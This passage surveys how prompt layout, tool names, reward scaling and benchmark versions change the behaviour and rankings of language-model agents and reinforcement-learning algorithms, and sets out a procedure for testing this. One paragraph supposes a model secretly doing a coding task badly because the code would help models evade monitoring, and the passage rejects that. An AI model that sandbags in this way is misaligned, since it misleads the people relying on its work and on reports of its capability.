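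Across the three models and four games, the friendly story raised cooperation by an average of 44 percentage points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report 31 points because they multiply every effect by 0.7 to be cautious. That factor is arbitrary, but the effect is large either way. The models' age is a bigger weakness. They appeared in 2022 and 2023, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current models.

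### One persona as prose, list or table

Two audits of social simulations by Ye, Cao and colleagues tested newer models with smaller changes of wording. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) reported the first results. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026) gave a fuller analysis, comparing GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models played 30 games per condition of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers did not train the models, so all the differences reflect test-time sensitivity.

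The researchers varied three parts of the prompt, one at a time:

- The persona describes a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play. It appears as prose, as a bulleted list or as a table.
- The instructions use standard game-theory terms, moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or the language of risk.
- The record of earlier rounds takes the form of a table or of sentences, with or without summary statistics.

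Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona but only 23.0% with the bulleted list, and they earned 1.48 points less per round with the list. The next table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
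|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2* | 77.7* | 36.0* | 7.7* |
| Instructions | 19.3* | 3.3* | 9.0 | 8.8* |
| Record of past rounds | 6.2* | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Layout thus mattered more than the wording of the rules in three of the four models. Layout had little effect on DeepSeek. In the May audit, switching from prose to a list changed its cooperation rate by only about 1 point.

In the May audit, GPT-5.2 also played against an opponent who always cooperates. It earned 2.00 points more per round when the persona was in a table than when it was in prose. Defecting against this opponent earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so the model must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose. The persona includes an instruction to maximise payoff, so the table led to the best policy against this opponent and the prose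 to the worst.

Two interacting agents can amplify such differences, as two learners can. In the October audit, changing the persona from prose to a list altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against four fixed opponents, and by 75 points when both players were copies of the model. When one copy defects, the defection appears in the other's record of the game, and the other may defect in response. Interaction also amplified the effect in Claude and Gemini, but reduced it by about 9 points in DeepSeek.

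A summary statistic can fail to show this kind of sensitivity. In a simulated social network with 100 users, Ye and colleagues wrote the same personas either as bullet points or as prose. GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action, such as posting or replying, in 99.7% of cases. But the share of its replies and reposts that went to users with opposing views was about 5 percentage points higher with prose personas than with bulleted ones.

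Giving agents different personas does not always change the results. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tried three personas in a Prisoner's Dilemma played on a network of hundreds of agents and found consistent results. The choice of model made a large difference.

### Renamed tools

Language-model agents also work with tools, such as a search function or a button on a web page. The prompt contains each tool's name and description, and the agent uses a tool by writing its name. A common way to train such agents is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on trajectories, in which the agent learns to imitate recorded runs of a stronger model completing many tasks. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* whether this training teaches the task or only the interface.

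The researchers changed the names of the actions in 16 environments and kept the tasks, the observations and the effects of every action the same. In one version the new names are synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and in another they are meaningless tokens. The prompt still describes what each action does, so an agent that reads the descriptions has the information it needs.

The sharpest drops were in WebShop, a simulated online shop. AgentLM-70B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 2, scored 50.2 with the original names and 2.3 and 0 in the two renamed versions. GPT-3.5, which did not have this fine-tuning, went from 46 to 56.4 and 50.5. But an agent can also fail without the fine-tuning. GPT-5 mini's score barely changed in one renamed version but dropped from 36.2 to 1.25 in the other.

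LLaMA 2 is from 2023, so the researchers also fine-tuned newer open models and tested them before and after. Renaming may make a task harder for any model, so the most informative comparison is between the trained and untrained model under the same names. The table shows how many points training added under the original names and, on average, across the two renamed versions.

| Model and environment | Original names | New names |
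|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, ALFWorld (household tasks) | +4.5 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, SciWorld (science experiments) | +26.6 | +9.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, WebShop | +79.3 | +73.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ALFWorld | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, SciWorld | +33.9 | +10.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, WebShop | +57.4 | +49.0 |

When the names changed, these models kept most of what they had learned in WebShop, about a third in SciWorld, and almost nothing in ALFWorld. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B did worse with the new names than it would have without the training. Testing only with the original names would not reveal these differences.

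In the failed runs, trained agents kept using action names that the environment had replaced. In WebShop, one agent kept writing "click" instead of "press", although each error message listed the valid actions. In ALFWorld, agents kept writing "go to" instead of "navigate to". Untrained models almost never used the old names.

Gu and colleagues then offered both names at once, with identical effects, and counted how often an agent used each. Their measure is

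IR = exp( (1/K) Σ ln[ (nₒ + 1)/(nₛ + 1) ] ),

where nₒ and nₛ are the numbers of calls to the old name and its synonym in one task, and the sum runs over the K tasks. A value of 1 means no preference. In ALFWorld, the value was 15.5 for AgentLM-13B and 0.96 for GPT-3.5. In WebShop, however, it was 1.0 for AgentLM-13B, whose score there nevertheless collapsed when only the new names were available. A lack of preference between two working names therefore does not guarantee that an agent can cope without the old one.

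More training sometimes reduces the problem. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B for eight epochs, its score on database tasks with the original names rose at first, while its score with new names fell. The score with new names later recovered, and the gap narrowed. The recovery was weaker on operating-system tasks.

These agents learned in one encoding and faced another only in testing, so this too is test-time sensitivity. It doesn't show that the training method favours particular names. If the researchers had trained the agents on "press" and tested them on "click", the agents might have failed on "click" instead. The failure is more revealing than it would be for an agent with a table, because a language model can work out from its prompt which new action corresponds to which old one.

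### Reinforcement learning on one interface or many

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) explain in *One Task, Many Interfaces* why reinforcement learning does not necessarily avoid the problem, even though the agent tries its own actions instead of copying another model's. If the tool names never change during training, an agent that reads the descriptions and an agent that recognises a familiar name make the same calls and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour reading the descriptions.

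*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, to train two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-4B, to call functions, and then tested them on changed interfaces. The changes lowered a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%. In one example, the tool "search_map_coordinates" was renamed "search_for_map_coordinates". An agent trained by imitation tended to use the old name, while one trained by reinforcement learning sometimes used the new one. In the failed cases, both used the old name.

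In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) changed more than names. They rewrote a set of tools in 31 ways, for instance by merging several tools into one, splitting one tool into many, or spreading a single action over several calls. A program translated every call back into the original action and checked that the environment reached the same state. They used 2,748 tasks to test eleven models, including GPT-6 Luna, which is much newer than the models in the game studies.

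Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on how the tools were presented. Splitting tools did little harm, but merging all of a domain's tools into one lowered success by a median of 19 points. The Qwen3.5 models were the most robust, though they also failed on some versions. Success varied by 32 points for each of the two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash. The closed models had the most trouble with versions that listed many tools, whereas most of the open models broke down when one action required several calls.

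Some of these versions are harder for reasons unrelated to naming. Splitting one action into several calls gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. One of the rewrites deletes the tools' descriptions, which leaves the possible actions unchanged but takes information away from the agent.

To test whether training on several interfaces reduces this sensitivity, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B either on the original tools alone or on a mixture of versions, using imitation or reinforcement learning. With both methods, training on the original tools alone left most of the sensitivity. Reinforcement learning on the mixture reduced it without lowering the score on the original tools. Imitation on the mixture improved performance on the versions in its training data but worsened it on others. The improvements extended to new combinations of the changes the model had trained on, but not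 to new kinds of change.

This limit is understandable because nobody can list all the ways to reword a task, whereas Other-Play can draw its random renamings from a complete list of a game's symmetries. An agent may learn to handle each variation it meets without learning that such variations are irrelevant.

Tajdini and colleagues therefore add a direct penalty for inconsistency. They show the model each task under two interfaces, x and x′, and match every tool a with its counterpart f(a). The penalty is

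Σ π(f(a) | x′) ln[ π(f(a) | x′)/π(a | x) ],

summed over the tools and the option of calling none. It is zero exactly when the model gives matching tools the same probability, which is the condition that equivariant networks satisfy by design. If the model picks the right one of two tools with probability 0.9 under the first interface and 0.6 under the second, the penalty is about 0.31. The reward still determines which tool is right, since a model could also be consistent by always choosing the wrong one.

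A second version of the penalty compares the model's average choices when it reasons separately under each interface. For this version, the researchers shuffle the tools and add an inferior copy of each, such as one described as outdated or slower. The model then has to read the descriptions to avoid the copies.

The method recovered 10.5% of accuracy on changed interfaces without reducing accuracy on the original one. It also did better than training on varied interfaces alone, in all three groups of changes that the researchers kept out of training. Part of the method requires no learning. Before the model sees a task, a program replaces the tool names with neutral ones such as "function_01", and afterwards it translates the model's calls back. If two interfaces differ only in their tool names, the model receives identical input from both.

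### When wording carries information

One could object to calling all this a defect, because wording can give an agent information that the payoffs leave out. A conversation between friends who want a compromise suggests that the other player will cooperate, and perhaps that the agent should care about that player's result. People respond to such cues too. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cooperated at different rates in the same Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market.

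GPT-4's results partly test this objection, which covers information about both the other player's likely behavior and the model's own goal. If the friendly story only changed what the model expected of the other player, its effect should depend on the game. In Stag Hunt, cooperation is the best reply to a cooperator, so the rise from 82% to nearly 100% makes sense. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is better whatever the other player does, so no expectation can justify the jump from 0% to 99%. In Snowdrift, the best reply to a cooperator is to defect, so expecting a friendly partner should have made GPT-4 less cooperative, but its cooperation rose from 0% to 99%. The story must therefore have changed the model's goal, or the model was responding to the word "friends" without considering the payoffs. Changing the goal might be a reasonable response to a prompt about compromise.

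Ye and colleagues make a related distinction in their May audit, between changes that are relevant to the claim a researcher wants to test and changes that are not. A different result after a relevant change shows where the claim holds, while a different result after an irrelevant change shows that the claim depends on the implementation. Not all the changes in their own instructions are irrelevant. The moral version describes defection as exploiting the other person "for personal gain", a judgement absent from the standard version. The risk version describes defecting as riskier, although a defector always gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get nothing. An agent that trusts this description has been misinformed, so a change in its behaviour is not clearly an error.

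The objection is much weaker for layout and tool names. The bulleted persona puts "Stay strategic and competitive" on its own line, while the prose version mentions staying competitive only in passing, but a careful reader is unlikely to read the two as opposite instructions. Once a model has received several error messages, nothing in the prompt justifies calling a tool that no longer exists. A model that cooperates more when told to be selfish is not following the plain meaning of the words.

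Both sides of the argument can apply to one case. Suppose a model does worse on a coding task when the prompt says that the code will help other models evade monitoring. The purpose of a task is real information, so it could justify openly declining the work, but it would not justify secretly doing the work badly.

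## Benchmark scores and rankings across versions of one task

Researchers usually compare learning algorithms by training them on a benchmark, a standard set of environments with an agreed way of scoring. If a change of encoding affects two algorithms differently, it may also change how they rank against each other.

Even an affine change to the rewards can change how algorithms rank. In the earlier example with two actions worth 3 and 5, an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 averages 4.90 per step, and a softmax learner at temperature 1 averages 4.76. If the programmer multiplies all rewards by ten, the averages become 49.0 and 50.0, and the softmax learner moves from second place to first. It would also have come first with the original rewards at a temperature of 0.1, so the ranking depends on the algorithms' settings as well as on the algorithms.

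### Three versions of Hopper

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that moves in two dimensions and has to hop forward without falling. Two popular benchmarks, OpenAI's Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, include versions of it that use the same physics simulator. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested whether algorithms perform alike on both versions. They added a third version, in which Gym's Hopper continues after a fall.

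| | Gym | Gym without early ending | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Four parts, three joints | Same | Extra link in the torso, four joints |
| Reward | Bonuses for staying upright and for forward speed, minus a small cost for large forces | Same | Between 0 and 1 per step, and 0 after a fall |
| Effect of a fall | Ends the episode | Episode continues | Episode continues |

The researchers trained three reward-based algorithms on each version, with 30 seeds. SAC learns without a model of the environment. MBPO learns a model and trains its policy partly on the model's predictions. ALM learns a compressed description of the states, a model and a policy with a single objective. The researchers used the same settings for each algorithm in all three versions.

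On the Gym version, the model-based algorithms MBPO and ALM performed as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind version, they ranked below SAC, which struggled but earned some reward while they earned none. Both still failed after moderate tuning. Another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on the DeepMind version, so the failure is not common to all model-based methods.

Early termination explains only part of the change. Without it, MBPO did worse on Gym's Hopper, but SAC and ALM scored about the same. ALM's failure on the DeepMind version must therefore have another cause, such as the extra joint or the different rewards.

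Each of these differences changes the task, so the versions are not equivalent. Renaming cannot turn a robot with three joints into one with four, and the two formulas reward different things. Removing the early ending changes the consequence of a fall, because a fallen robot in the original Gym version loses all later rewards. The best policies may differ in all three versions, so a change in ranking could correctly reflect differences between the tasks. The study therefore cannot show that any of these algorithms depends on the encoding in the strict sense.

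The algorithms' settings may also have contributed, since all of the algorithms were first published with results on the Gym version. Good agents on an older Gym Hopper earn about 3,000 points in 1,000 steps, or 3 per step, whereas the DeepMind version gives at most 1 per step. An entropy bonus of fixed weight would therefore count about three times as much relative to the reward in the DeepMind version. Voelcker and colleagues did not vary the reward scale separately, so their results cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

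The study shows that a description such as "make a one-legged robot hop forward" is not enough to predict which algorithm will do best. Voelcker and colleagues argue that an algorithm that performs well on a benchmark should also do well on other environments with similar objectives. This is their reply to the objection that different results are unsurprising when even the observations and actions differ. Their standard is stricter than invariance to equivalent encodings, because it also covers modest changes to the task itself.

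Their fourth algorithm, DIAYN, receives no reward from the environment. It learns a set of "skills" that a second network can tell apart from the states they lead to. In the original experiments, which used a Hopper with early ending, the robot learned a variety of movements. On the DeepMind version, it mostly folded itself into a distinctive pose within the first 100 steps and stayed there. Static poses are easy to tell apart and falling doesn't end the episode, so training does little to encourage movement. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers judged the behaviour by eye, used their own reimplementation and compared it with previously published results.

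### Seeds, codebases and environments

Algorithm scores also vary for reasons unrelated to encoding. In 2017, alongside their experiment on reward scaling, Henderson and colleagues measured the effects of several other factors on simulated robots. They compared the policy-gradient methods DDPG, PPO, ACKTR and TRPO, the forerunner of PPO. The table gives average returns.

| Environment | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
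|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 3,043 | 1,255 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,715 | 2,965 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 2,926 | 3,072 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 107 | 214 |

The ranking on HalfCheetah is the exact reverse of that on the other three tasks. Different tasks can produce different rankings, but a paper that reported only HalfCheetah would mislead readers about DDPG.

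Because of the reward formula, a higher return does not always mean that an agent has learned the intended movement. In Hopper, DDPG learned to stay upright until the time limit, which earns about 1,000 points from the survival bonus alone. In Swimmer, a robot that curls up and flails can earn about 130 points, more than PPO's average.

The choice of codebase mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. With the same network size and nominally the same settings, TRPO averaged 1,939 on HalfCheetah in its original code, 834 in a second codebase and 205 in a third. Three versions of DDPG averaged 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573. Depending on the codebases compared, DDPG scores about twenty times as much as TRPO or slightly less than TRPO. Settings can matter even more. With a larger policy network, PPO's average on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61.

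Variation between random seeds can also look like a real effect. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed significantly in a t-test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will differ greatly by chance, so this example does not show how often seeds alone produce a significant result. It does show that an experiment with five seeds per encoding could find an encoding effect where none exists.

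More recent experiments show that the problem with codebases has persisted.

### Five versions of PPO

In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found 23 papers that treated different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable. To test this assumption, they ran five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, with matching settings and five seeds per game. Three implementations beat a professional human tester in about half of their runs, and the other two in less than 15%.

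The three stronger implementations were about equal when averaged over all games, but they differed significantly in nine of them. With 56 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three such games, and three of the nine have p-values between 0.01 and 0.03. Others have p-values far too small to be due to chance.

One cause turned out to be the environment's time limit. Two of the implementations used a version of the games that stopped every episode after 108,000 frames, while the third, Baselines, used one with a higher limit. Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the same limit and trained it again:

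| Game | Baselines, higher limit | Baselines, 108,000 frames | Other two implementations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | 881,192 and 946,388 |
| Double Dunk | −13.4 | −3.0 | −2.7 and −3.4 |
| Tennis | −14.2 | −3.9 | −4.2 and −4.2 |

After the correction, the significant differences in these three games disappeared, but six games still differed. The apparent difference between implementations of PPO was therefore partly a difference between encodings of the games. The limit can affect the score directly as well as through learning, because an agent that survives longer has more time to collect points. The researchers also tested two differences in how the programs handled gradients, but neither explained the results.

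A smaller experiment with five implementations of DQN showed another difference in encoding. DQN usually receives the last few frames of a game together. At the start of an episode, when there are too few frames, one implementation repeated the frames it had, while another filled the gaps with zeros. The implementations learned at different speeds, but they also differed in how they reduced exploration, and the researchers did not separate the two effects.

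Hundal and colleagues repeated three experiments from an earlier study of DDPG on HalfCheetah, using a different implementation. The original study had found a best network size, reward scale and batch size. Hundal and colleagues reproduced only the batch size result. In their experiments, the recommended network size was no better than one of the alternatives, and no reward scale was clearly better than the others. Both advantages disappeared rather than reversed, although the researchers call these results "flipped". Advice about reward scaling may therefore apply only to the implementation on which it was tested.

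### Simulators rewritten for speed

Programmers often rewrite environments so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. Because they intend the new version to be the same task, these rewrites are useful tests of equivalence in practice.

In *JAXtari* (2026), Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rebuilt more than 45 Atari games. The new games are independent programs, so small differences in timing, collisions and random events may remain. To look for errors, they had one language-model agent write a specification of each game from manuals and documentation, and another compare the code with it. People then played the old and new versions side by side.

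The researchers also trained PPO on the screen images of 15 games in both versions, with three seeds per game. The learning curves had similar shapes, and the final returns were of the same order of magnitude. Two scores of the same order of magnitude can still differ several-fold, and a difference that large could easily reorder algorithms with similar scores. The curves cover only PPO, so they cannot show whether two algorithms would keep their ranking. Delfosse and colleagues warn against using their games as a drop-in substitute for the originals.

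The new games can also describe each screen as a list of objects and their positions. Agents trained on these lists had learning curves that differed more from those on the original games than the curves of agents trained on images did. The rules were the same, so the form of the observations affected learning, though the network may account for some of the difference because lists don't need the image-processing layers that screens do.

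*Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026) sets a stricter standard. For any seed and any sequence of actions, the original and the port must produce the same observations, rewards and endings at every step. Any learning algorithm would then have the same experience in both versions. Nobody can check every sequence, so the researchers compared 100 episodes of each environment. They required exact agreement, except in HalfCheetah, where they allowed errors of up to 0.001 per step.

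Language-model coding agents wrote the ports, and whole-episode comparisons alone gave them too little information to find their mistakes. After 42 rounds of repairs, the HalfCheetah port was still wrong. With separate tests for each component, the coding agent found errors such as a wrong sign in one of the forces and completed the port in five rounds.

Finally, the researchers trained agents in one version and tested them in both. They used a pair of one-sided tests to check whether the difference in score was reliably smaller than a chosen margin. Passing these tests is better evidence of equivalence than finding no significant difference in an ordinary test, which can miss a real difference when there are too few runs. They report that all five environments passed. However, HalfCheetah agents trained in the port had average scores of 1,026 and 1,133 in the two versions. The difference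 of 107 is larger than the margin of 100, so these averages do not support a pass.

These tests measure how one trained agent performs in two versions of the environment. They do not compare agents trained in different versions, but the published scores allow that comparison. The next table gives the average score and standard deviation over ten seeds in the original environment.

| Environment | Trained in the original | Trained in the port |
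|---|---|---|
| Pong (return) | 28.04 ± 0.29 | 28.22 ± 0.20 |
| Pokémon Red (return) | 11.99 ± 0.15 | 12.06 ± 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah (return) | 1,389 ± 511 | 1,133 ± 562 |
| Pokémon card game (win rate) | 54.3% ± 4.5 | 55.8% ± 4.2 |
| Pokémon battles (win rate) | 31.3% ± 0.7 | 40.6% ± 0.3 |

The HalfCheetah averages differ by 256 points, only slightly more than the standard error of that difference (about 240). Chance could explain the gap, but a substantial real effect is also possible. The gap in Pokémon battles is far too large to come from random seeds. One possible reason is the amount of practice, because training ran at 681 steps per second in the original and about 15 million in the port. A faithful port can therefore still produce different agents if it changes how much training a researcher can do.

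Karten and colleagues add that their transfer test can only reveal errors in situations that the tested agents reach. A stronger agent may reach other situations, where the port could still contain errors.

### Combining scores from several tasks

Changing the units of one game's scores can change a benchmark's ranking even if every agent stays the same. Suppose algorithm X scores 10 in one game and 300 in another, while algorithm Y scores 20 and 200. X has the higher average, 155 against 110. If the first game multiplied its scores by 100, the averages would be 650 for X and 1,100 for Y, and Y would rank first.

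Atari researchers avoid this problem by using a human-normalised score,

(agent's score − random player's score)/(human's score − random player's score).

An affine change to a game's points cancels out of this formula, as it does in GRPO's group normalisation. Other order-preserving changes, such as taking the square root of every score, generally change the normalised scores and can change their average across games.

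Hundal and colleagues also used the probability of improvement, which depends only on the order of scores. For each game, they paired every run of X with every run of Y and calculated the share of pairs in which X scored higher, counting ties as half. They then averaged these shares over all games. Changing the scores without changing their order does not affect the result, provided the agents do not train on the new scores. However, a win by one point counts as much as a win by a million.

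Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose three algorithms rank, from best to worst, X, Y, Z in the first game, Y, Z, X in the second and Z, X, Y in the third. X then beats Y in two of the three games, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two, so the comparisons don't identify an overall best algorithm.

### Translating agents between frameworks

Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether agents keep their rankings when the formal definition of reinforcement learning changes. They define a framework as a set of agents, a set of environments, and a function V that gives the expected total reward of each agent in each environment. An agent can base each action on the whole history, including past rewards, so a learning algorithm counts as an agent.

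A transformation from framework F to framework G consists of two maps. The first converts each agent π of F into an agent π′ of G. The second runs in the opposite direction and converts each environment μ of G into an environment μ′ of F. For any two agents π and ρ of F and any environment μ of G, the maps must satisfy

V(π′, μ) < V(ρ′, μ) if and only if V(π, μ′) < V(ρ, μ′).

The converted agents must therefore rank in the same order in μ as the originals do in μ′. Two further conditions rule out trivial cases, such as one where all converted agents get the same score everywhere.

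For example, suppose F allows any whole number as a reward and G allows only even numbers. A programmer can adapt an agent from F to G by adding a step that halves each reward before the agent receives it. Halving the rewards of an environment in G likewise turns it into one in F. Every agent then behaves as before, and their ranking stays the same.

Alexander and Pedersen compare agents across all environments by treating each environment as a vote for the agent that scores higher in it. To prevent circular results, they restrict which sets of environments count as a majority. The main requirement is that the overlap of two majorities is also a majority. If X outscores Y in one majority and Y outscores Z in another, then X outscores Z in the environments common to both, which also form a majority.

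Their preservation theorem states that a transformation preserves such comparisons exactly: ρ does at least as well as π in F if and only if ρ′ does at least as well as π′ in G. This holds only if the voting rule for F is the translation of the rule for G. The theorem does not guarantee that two independently chosen benchmarks will agree.

The rule is also impractical for an actual benchmark. With a finite number of environments, a rule can meet all the requirements only if a single environment decides every vote. For a benchmark of 56 Atari games, that would mean choosing one game and ignoring the rest. Alexander and Pedersen's approach avoids this only with infinitely many environments.

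They then consider four frameworks, one for each combination of deterministic or random agents with deterministic or random environments. They report that five of the twelve possible directions of translation have a transformation and seven do not. No two frameworks can be translated both ways.

The argument is clearest when random agents are translated into a framework where agents and environments are deterministic and rewards are whole numbers. Suppose one agent scores 0 in some environment and another scores 1. Random agents can imitate the second with probability 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the first otherwise, so their scores keep rising but stay below 1. In the target framework, every total score is a whole number, and an endless rising series of whole numbers cannot stay below another whole number. Therefore, no translation can preserve the order of the scores.

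This argument, together with the translations that exist, rules out all four directions from random to deterministic agents. The proofs for the other three directions compare one agent's scores in different environments and assume that a transformation preserves their order. The published definition requires a transformation to preserve only the order of agents within each environment. Under this weaker requirement, transformations exist in these three directions, but they discard almost everything about an agent. For example, one can sort deterministic agents into two groups by their first action and convert every agent in a group into the same agent. All seven negative results hold if the definition also requires a transformation to preserve the order of each agent's scores across environments.

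The proofs also require rewards to be whole numbers, and Alexander and Pedersen leave open whether the results hold for fractions. Their theorem therefore does not directly show a problem with ordinary benchmarks. A related loss occurs in practice when researchers test a random policy by always taking its most probable action. Two agents that choose the better of two actions 60% and 90% of the time then act identically and get the same score.

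### What a benchmark has to predict

One could reply that a benchmark need not give the same ranking in every encoding, as long as it predicts which algorithm will do best on the task of interest. An engineer who needs a controller for a particular robot can compare algorithms in a simulator of that robot. If the simulator is accurate, the engineer need not care whether another version of the task would produce a different ranking.

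This reply works when someone has specified the task of interest, but research papers seldom do. In the essay *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that every paper about a new algorithm implicitly claims that its results will carry over to other problems. Almost all readers care about Atari scores only as evidence of progress on a "hidden challenge problem". Nobody has defined that problem, so readers cannot check whether an improvement on Atari also helps there.

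If SAC beats MBPO on one version of Hopper and loses to it on another, at most one of these versions can correctly predict which algorithm will do better on any given task. A researcher who uses one version to make that prediction therefore has to explain why that version is the relevant one. Voelcker and colleagues want the field to develop measurable properties of environments for this purpose. They cite the "effective horizon", a measure of how hard exploration is, as an early example.

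Vinitsky attributes PPO's continued popularity after ten years to the lack of an agreed procedure for ranking algorithms. He thinks that better algorithms may well exist but that their published scores do not persuade anyone to switch. PPO's success in games, robotics and language models is better evidence that it will work on the next problem than a higher score on a standard benchmark would be.

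The amount of training data can also change a ranking. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that how algorithms rank with one amount of data does not reliably predict how they rank with another, and that this has led researchers to wrong conclusions.

Vinitsky proposes testing algorithms on a very large number of environments and applying an explicit ranking rule. This takes a lot of computation, since even 50 seeds can be too few for a reliable comparison. Fast simulators reduce the time needed, but they help algorithms that spend most of their time waiting for the environment much more than those that spend most of it updating their networks.

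Adding environments also helps only if their encodings vary. Atari experiments commonly use the same frame skip, frame stacking and small grey images for every game. An algorithm that happens to suit these conventions has an advantage in all 56 games, and adding more games with the same conventions would not reveal that advantage.

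## How to test whether an agent depends on the encoding

To find out whether an algorithm or an agent depends on the encoding, an experimenter has to change the encoding deliberately and keep everything else fixed. The procedure has six steps:

1. State the claim: which kind of equivalence relates the encodings, whether the test concerns training or finished agents, what to measure, and how large a difference would matter.
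2. Generate several encodings from that kind of equivalence.
3. Check that they are equivalent by replaying matched actions.
4. Train or test agents in every encoding, with several seeds.
5. Separate the variation between encodings from the variation between seeds.
6. Test for equivalence, and compare the agents' behaviour as well as their scores.

What the program may change depends on the claim being tested. To test whether names affect an algorithm, the program draws random one-to-one renamings of the states and actions. To test whether affine changes to the payoffs affect it, the program draws a positive multiplier and a constant. If the encodings share only the order of their payoffs, different behaviour could be correct. Random draws are better than hand-picked encodings, because a person may pick the ones most likely to show an effect. Entering the original encoding twice under different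 labels also helps, because any difference between the two copies must come from chance or a bug.

To measure training-time sensitivity, the experimenter trains new agents in each encoding. Test-time sensitivity is measured by running several trained agents in every encoding. Testing one agent for a thousand episodes gives a precise result for that agent, but little information about the next one the algorithm would produce.

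### Replaying matched actions

A replay test takes a sequence of actions from the original environment, translates them, and performs them in the new encoding. It then checks that each state, reward and ending is the translation of the original one. For example, if the new encoding doubles rewards and adds 3, a reward of 1 should become 5.

In a random environment, the two versions also need matching random outcomes. As with renamed actions, using the same seed may not ensure this, so the replay can fail even when the environments are isomorphic. The simplest solution is to keep a single simulator and put a translation layer around it. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that could be used to implement such a layer, since it can intercept the functions that reset an environment and advance it by one step.

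*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) shows what can go wrong without this check. The paper reproduces an experiment in which an agent plans a path through two simulated rooms. In the final set-up, replaying recorded actions reproduced the recorded path with an error of 0.000 after one step and after forty. Before each evaluation, the program also compared recorded images with newly drawn ones in the trained model's internal representation. The typical distance between them was 0.01, and the program did not report a success rate if the distance exceeded 1. In an earlier, low-resolution version of the environment, the distance was 61, which invalidated the planning results from three training runs.

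Tests of single components are also useful. *NetForge RL* (2026), a simulator for cyber defence, can express an action's effect either as a change to the state or as a list of commands, and an automatic test confirms that both forms earn the same reward when an attacker gains access rights. In the port of Pokémon battles by Karten and colleagues, tests of single components caught 68% of the bugs, tests of interactions 24%, and comparisons of whole episodes 8%. Because the component tests ran first, these shares can't be used to rank the methods, but the whole-episode comparisons did find bugs that the smaller tests had missed.

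### Separating encodings from seeds

Let Y be the score of one training run in one encoding. A simple model is

Y = μ + e + u,

where μ is the overall mean, e is the effect of the encoding and u is the effect of the seed. If the two effects are independent, their variances add:

Var(Y) = σ²ₑ + σ²ᵤ.

The averages for different encodings will differ even if σ²ₑ is zero, because each average contains seed noise. With n seeds per encoding, this noise contributes σ²ᵤ/n to the variance of the averages. The estimate of the encoding variance is therefore

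σ²ₑ ≈ (variance of the encodings' averages) − (average variance within an encoding)/n.

Suppose four encodings with ten seeds each have average success rates of 0.50, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.66, and the standard deviation within each is 0.15. The variance of the four averages is 0.0045, and seed noise accounts for 0.15²/10 = 0.0023 of it, so about half of the apparent variation between encodings is noise. The rest corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05, although an estimate from only four encodings is very rough. Subtracting the seed noise can give a negative number, which means that the averages vary no more than they would from seeds alone.

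*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to language-model agents. It subtracts each task's mean score before pooling the tasks, because if one task is easier than another, pooling the raw scores makes the difference between tasks look like a difference between configurations.

If an experimenter wants to know how an algorithm performs across a whole family of encodings, the variance of the overall average over K encodings with n seeds each is

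σ²ₑ/K + σ²ᵤ/(Kn).

More seeds reduce only the second term. With the variances from the example, forty training runs give the following results.

| Encodings | Seeds per encoding | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.034 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.026 |

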